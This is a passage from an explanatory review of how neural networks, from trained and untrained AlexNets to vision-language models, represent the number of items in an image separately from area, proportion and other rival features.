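The comparison between networks is only a correlation, because training changes much besides these two measures. Cho and colleagues therefore edited the activity of trained networks directly, leaving the images and weights alone. One edit smoothly distorted the activity within the two subspaces to change the angle by up to 15° in either direction, with little effect on overlap. The other multiplied the spread around each condition's average by a factor *a* between ¼ and 4:

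**x**_new = **x** + (*a* − 1)**QQ**ᵀ(**x** − **μ**)

In this formula, **x** is the activity for one image, **μ** is the average for its condition, and **QQ**ᵀ restricts the change to the two subspaces. The angle stays the same because the averages do not change.

After each edit, they trained new linear decoders and measured their accuracy. They also removed all variation along one quantity's subspace and measured how much this increased the error of the other quantity's decoder. Greater overlap made the decoders less accurate and the increase in error larger. A larger angle made the increase smaller but hardly changed accuracy.

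Accuracy can stay the same because each new decoder adjusts its weights to the new angle. The effect on damage follows almost directly from the definitions. If a decoder reads number only along AlexNet's number direction, removing the proportion subspace leaves sin²θ of its signal, where θ is the angle between that direction and the subspace. This is about 1% at 5.8° and 27% at 31.6°. The experiment also shows that real decoders, which can use the whole layer, do rely on these directions. It does not provide a way to improve a network, because changing the overlap requires knowing the correct condition of every test image.

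The same removal was used to test the effect of training. Only five of the 12 networks allow a comparison for number, because in the others the number decoder did no better before training than always giving the middle answer. Training made the readout of number less dependent on proportion in four of the five, including AlexNet, where the error added by the removal fell from 3.2 dots to 2.0. Ten networks allow a comparison for proportion. The added error fell with training in four of them and rose in six, so training did not generally make the readout of proportion less dependent on number.

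### Different kinds of training

Cho and colleagues trained AlexNet in several other ways. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, trains a network to match two altered versions of the same image, without labels. They used it on photographs and on four kinds of synthetic image: random noise, gratings (regular stripes), images with some of the statistical properties of photographs, and "shaders", which are patterns drawn by small programs. They also shuffled the labels of the photographs, so that the network had to learn arbitrary pairings. Random guessing would give the exact number of dots 3.3% of the time.

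| Training | Principal angle | Overlap | Exact number | Conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 21.4% | 49.9% |
| Photographs, correct labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 29.2% | 60.6% |
| Photographs, shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 4.9% | 59.3% |
| Photographs, no labels | 46.8° | 0.065 | 21.4% | 61.6% |
| Noise, no labels | 1.6° | 0.561 | 5.9% | 72.5% |
| Gratings, no labels | 35.5° | 0.211 | 18.7% | 65.9% |
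| Statistical images, no labels | 39.9° | 0.062 | 21.1% | 65.9% |
| Shaders, no labels | 58.3° | 0.052 | 20.1% | 59.6% |

Training on shaders without labels produces the largest angle and the smallest overlap, so the separation requires neither labels nor photographs. Training alone is not enough, because training on shuffled labels or noise leaves the subspaces more closely aligned than random weights do. When labels are partly shuffled, the separation increases with the share of correct labels. A network trained on photographs whose sharpness, colour and contrast improved gradually, as an infant's vision does, reached an angle of 51.9°.

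Greater separation did not always make number easier to read out. The network trained on shaders identified the exact number slightly less often than the untrained one, although its angle was ten times as large. Only training with correct labels and training to recognise how far a photograph had been rotated improved on the untrained score. Training without labels improved the readout of proportion more consistently, raising it from 69% to between 75% and 82% in all networks except those trained on noise or gratings.

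The noise-trained network is a different kind of exception, with the highest accuracy in the table on conflict pairs but almost the worst geometry. However, it scored only 52.3% on congruent pairs, and its number decoder had a larger average error than always giving the middle answer would. Cho and colleagues consider the cause unclear. A classifier slightly biased towards the image with fewer white dots would do well on conflict pairs and badly on congruent ones, as this network does. Averaging the two kinds of pair largely cancels such a bias. The noise-trained network then scores 62.4%, below the untrained network (63.4%) and the one trained on labelled photographs (69.8%), so it is no longer an exception.

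### Why proportion is an easier case than area

The proportion of black dots can vary independently of number, because changing some black dots to white leaves the total number of dots and their sizes and positions the same. This is not true of all the magnitudes at issue in the debate over number. Total area and item area cannot both be independent of number, because number is total area divided by item area.

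The angle between number and proportion may also reflect how a layer responds to colour. Suppose each white dot adds a fixed set of activations **w** to the layer, and each black dot adds a set **b**. Adding dots then moves the activity along **w** + **b** on average, and changing black dots to white moves it along **w** − **b**. The cosine of the angle between these directions is:

cos θ = (|**w**|² − |**b**|²) / (|**w** + **b**| |**w** − **b**|)

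The directions are perpendicular whenever white and black dots affect the layer equally strongly, even if they activate mostly the same units. Real layers do not simply add the effects of individual dots, but training could still widen the angle just by balancing the responses to the two colours. That change would be unrelated to dot size or spread.

Cho and colleagues control area and extent, but they do not measure how far number is separated from either. The angle increases and the overlap falls within each of the three versions of the images, so the result does not come from pooling them. They also trained a decoder for number on the original images and tested it, without retraining, on new images in which total area rose with number, was balanced, or fell as number rose. The trained AlexNets were more accurate than the untrained ones in every case. This is their most relevant test for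 the dispute over magnitude, but it compares trained and untrained networks and does not show that either is unaffected by area.

The direction labelled "number" is whatever changes in a layer when images contain more dots. Total perimeter could account for part of that direction, because it increases with number whether dot size or total area is held constant. The same method could answer the question about area more directly if it used number and DeWind's size axis instead of number and proportion.

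### Area, brightness and hull against number

Zorzi and Testolin had already found a similar effect of learning with area as the rival quantity. In half of their test pairs, the image with more items also had a larger total area, a longer total outline and larger items. In the other half, all three features ran against number. When one image had twice as many items as the other, Zorzi and Testolin obtained these results:

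| Network | Features agree with number | Features run against number |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 99% | 65% |
| After learning from unlabelled images | 97% | 96% |

The untrained network performed above chance even when the features conflicted with number, so its answers did not simply follow area or outline length. After learning, the conflict made almost no difference to its performance. Reversing total outline length is particularly useful because the matched image sets of Nasr and colleagues let outline length rise with number. The reversed features did not include convex hull or density.

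Kondapaneni and Perona (2024), in *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, obtained a number signal from a different task, modelled on a child playing with toys and a bowl. The network was trained to classify an action as putting an object in, taking one out or shaking the bowl, using pictures of the scene before and after the action. Its first three layers came from a trained AlexNet, and the rest were trained on scenes with at most three objects. The labels did not include the number of objects, although putting and taking always change that number and shaking never does.

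The network reduces each picture to two values. When Kondapaneni and Perona showed it pictures of up to 30 squares, the pictures fell along a line in almost perfect order of number, and distance along the line gave estimates within 10 to 15% of the true number. Pictures with up to about six objects formed separate clusters. The line also appeared when the network produced as many as 256 values per picture, and a straight line then approximated the results with an error of less than 3%. So this network discarded most of what did not vary with number, whereas a layer with mixed coding can keep number and size in separate directions.

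In the harder version of the task, the squares were 10 to 30 pixels wide and their contrast ranged from about 10% to 100%. In their supplement, Kondapaneni and Perona looked for pictures in which a rival feature happened to decrease as the number of squares increased. The table gives one example for each feature and shows the feature's value relative to its value in the picture of 16 squares.

| Feature running against number | With 14 squares | With 18 squares | Estimates for 14, 16 and 18 |
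|---|---|---|---|
| Average intensity | 41% higher | 31% lower | 12.8, 14.0, 16.6 |
| Summed area | 13% higher | 29% lower | 13.2, 14.4, 15.6 |
| Convex hull area | 20% higher | 27% lower | 13.2, 15.3, 16.4 |

The estimates are too low but in the right order each time. An estimate based on the rival feature alone would have reversed the order. The example for summed area is also evidence against estimates based on total perimeter. If the squares varied in size by about the same amount in each picture, their total perimeter was roughly 10% shorter with 18 squares than with 16.

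Kondapaneni and Perona repeated the comparison with 4,650 pictures and found no large, systematic effect of any of the three features, although a few error rates changed slightly with them. This is stronger evidence about number than most studies of object-trained networks offer, because it includes the convex hull. However, the comparison reverses only one feature at a time, so the network's estimate could still depend on any others that still rise with number. The result also comes from a network whose training distinguished scenes by changes in number.

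### Groups of real objects

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, looked for number in the 1,000 output units of a trained AlexNet, one for each object category. They cut objects out of photographs and placed one to seven of them on a black background, shrinking them as their number rose to keep their total area roughly constant. The average activation of the output units increased with the number of objects, while its variation from picture to picture decreased.

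Total area cannot explain this increase, but item size might. Wu and colleagues measured activation relative to the highest activation in the layer, so the average rises when no category is much more active than the rest. Seven small objects probably make one category stand out less than one large object does, which would raise the average even if nothing in the layer tracks number. The pattern also appeared when white noise replaced the objects, so it does not depend on recognising them.

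They then trained a small network to estimate the number of objects in ordinary photographs from 61 output units whose activation consistently rose or fell with number. When two new photographs differed by three objects, the network identified the one with more about 72% of the time. It performed at chance when they scrambled the photographs but kept the strength of each spatial frequency, so contrast energy alone does not explain its success. But they did not control for area, size or spread in these photographs. Photographs with seven labelled objects may also show different kinds of places from photographs with one. The experiment that matched area used different pictures from the one with the successful readout, and neither shows a readout of number that is independent of area.

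### Vision-language models

A vision-language model connects an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models on 10,800 synthetic images with 1 to 100 objects. The models chose the number from 12 options, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. In the baseline images, every object had the same area, so total area rose with number. "Size-incongruent" images kept total area constant, and "space-incongruent" images kept object size constant and the circumference of the convex hull roughly constant. The table shows average accuracy for the four stronger and three weaker models.

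| Images | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Size-incongruent | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Space-incongruent | 77.7% | 20.9% |

Accuracy rose when total area was held constant. It should have fallen if the models had estimated number from total area, so the rise is good evidence against that strategy. It does not show that the models represent number better without the area cue, because the objects were also larger and may have been easier to make out. A single object was 500 pixels wide in these images and 50 in the baseline, and objects in the two sets were the same size only when an image contained 100 of them. CLIP, one of the weaker models, shrinks each image from 1,024 to 224 pixels across, which leaves a baseline object about 11 pixels wide.

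Fixing the convex hull made no significant difference on average in either group of models. Individual models could have changed in opposite directions, but their answers evidently did not depend much on how spread out the objects were.

Fu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify number from the activity of each layer in the models. The probes succeeded from early in the image encoder onward. The stronger and weaker models differed mainly in the layers of the language model, so the researchers attribute the difference in counting to that stage.

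These probes cannot distinguish number from total area. Fu and colleagues trained them on images of plain dots that reused the positions and areas of the baseline objects. Every dot had the same area, so total area was exactly proportional to number, and total perimeter and density rose with it. A probe of an early layer could therefore succeed on area alone. The encoders are transformers, which first cut an image into square patches and convert each patch into a list of values, each a weighted sum of the patch's pixels. Fu and colleagues averaged these lists over all the patches. At the first stage, this average depends only on the summed pixel values, which for dots of one colour reflect total area. Early probes would therefore be expected to succeed even if the encoder had not yet separated any dots from one another.

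Results from the four transformer encoders that Cho and colleagues tested are somewhat better evidence. A linear decoder identified the exact number, from 1 to 30, in 28 to 31% of images after training, compared with 3 to 6% before. The images controlled dot size, total area or extent, so neither item area nor total area could have been the only cue across all of them, though total perimeter might have helped. The test in which total area decreased as number increased covered only AlexNet.

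Fu and colleagues already have the images for a similar test on transformers. They could train a probe on the baseline images and apply it without retraining to the images with constant total area. If the probe relies on total area, its estimate should be roughly the same for 2 objects as for 74.
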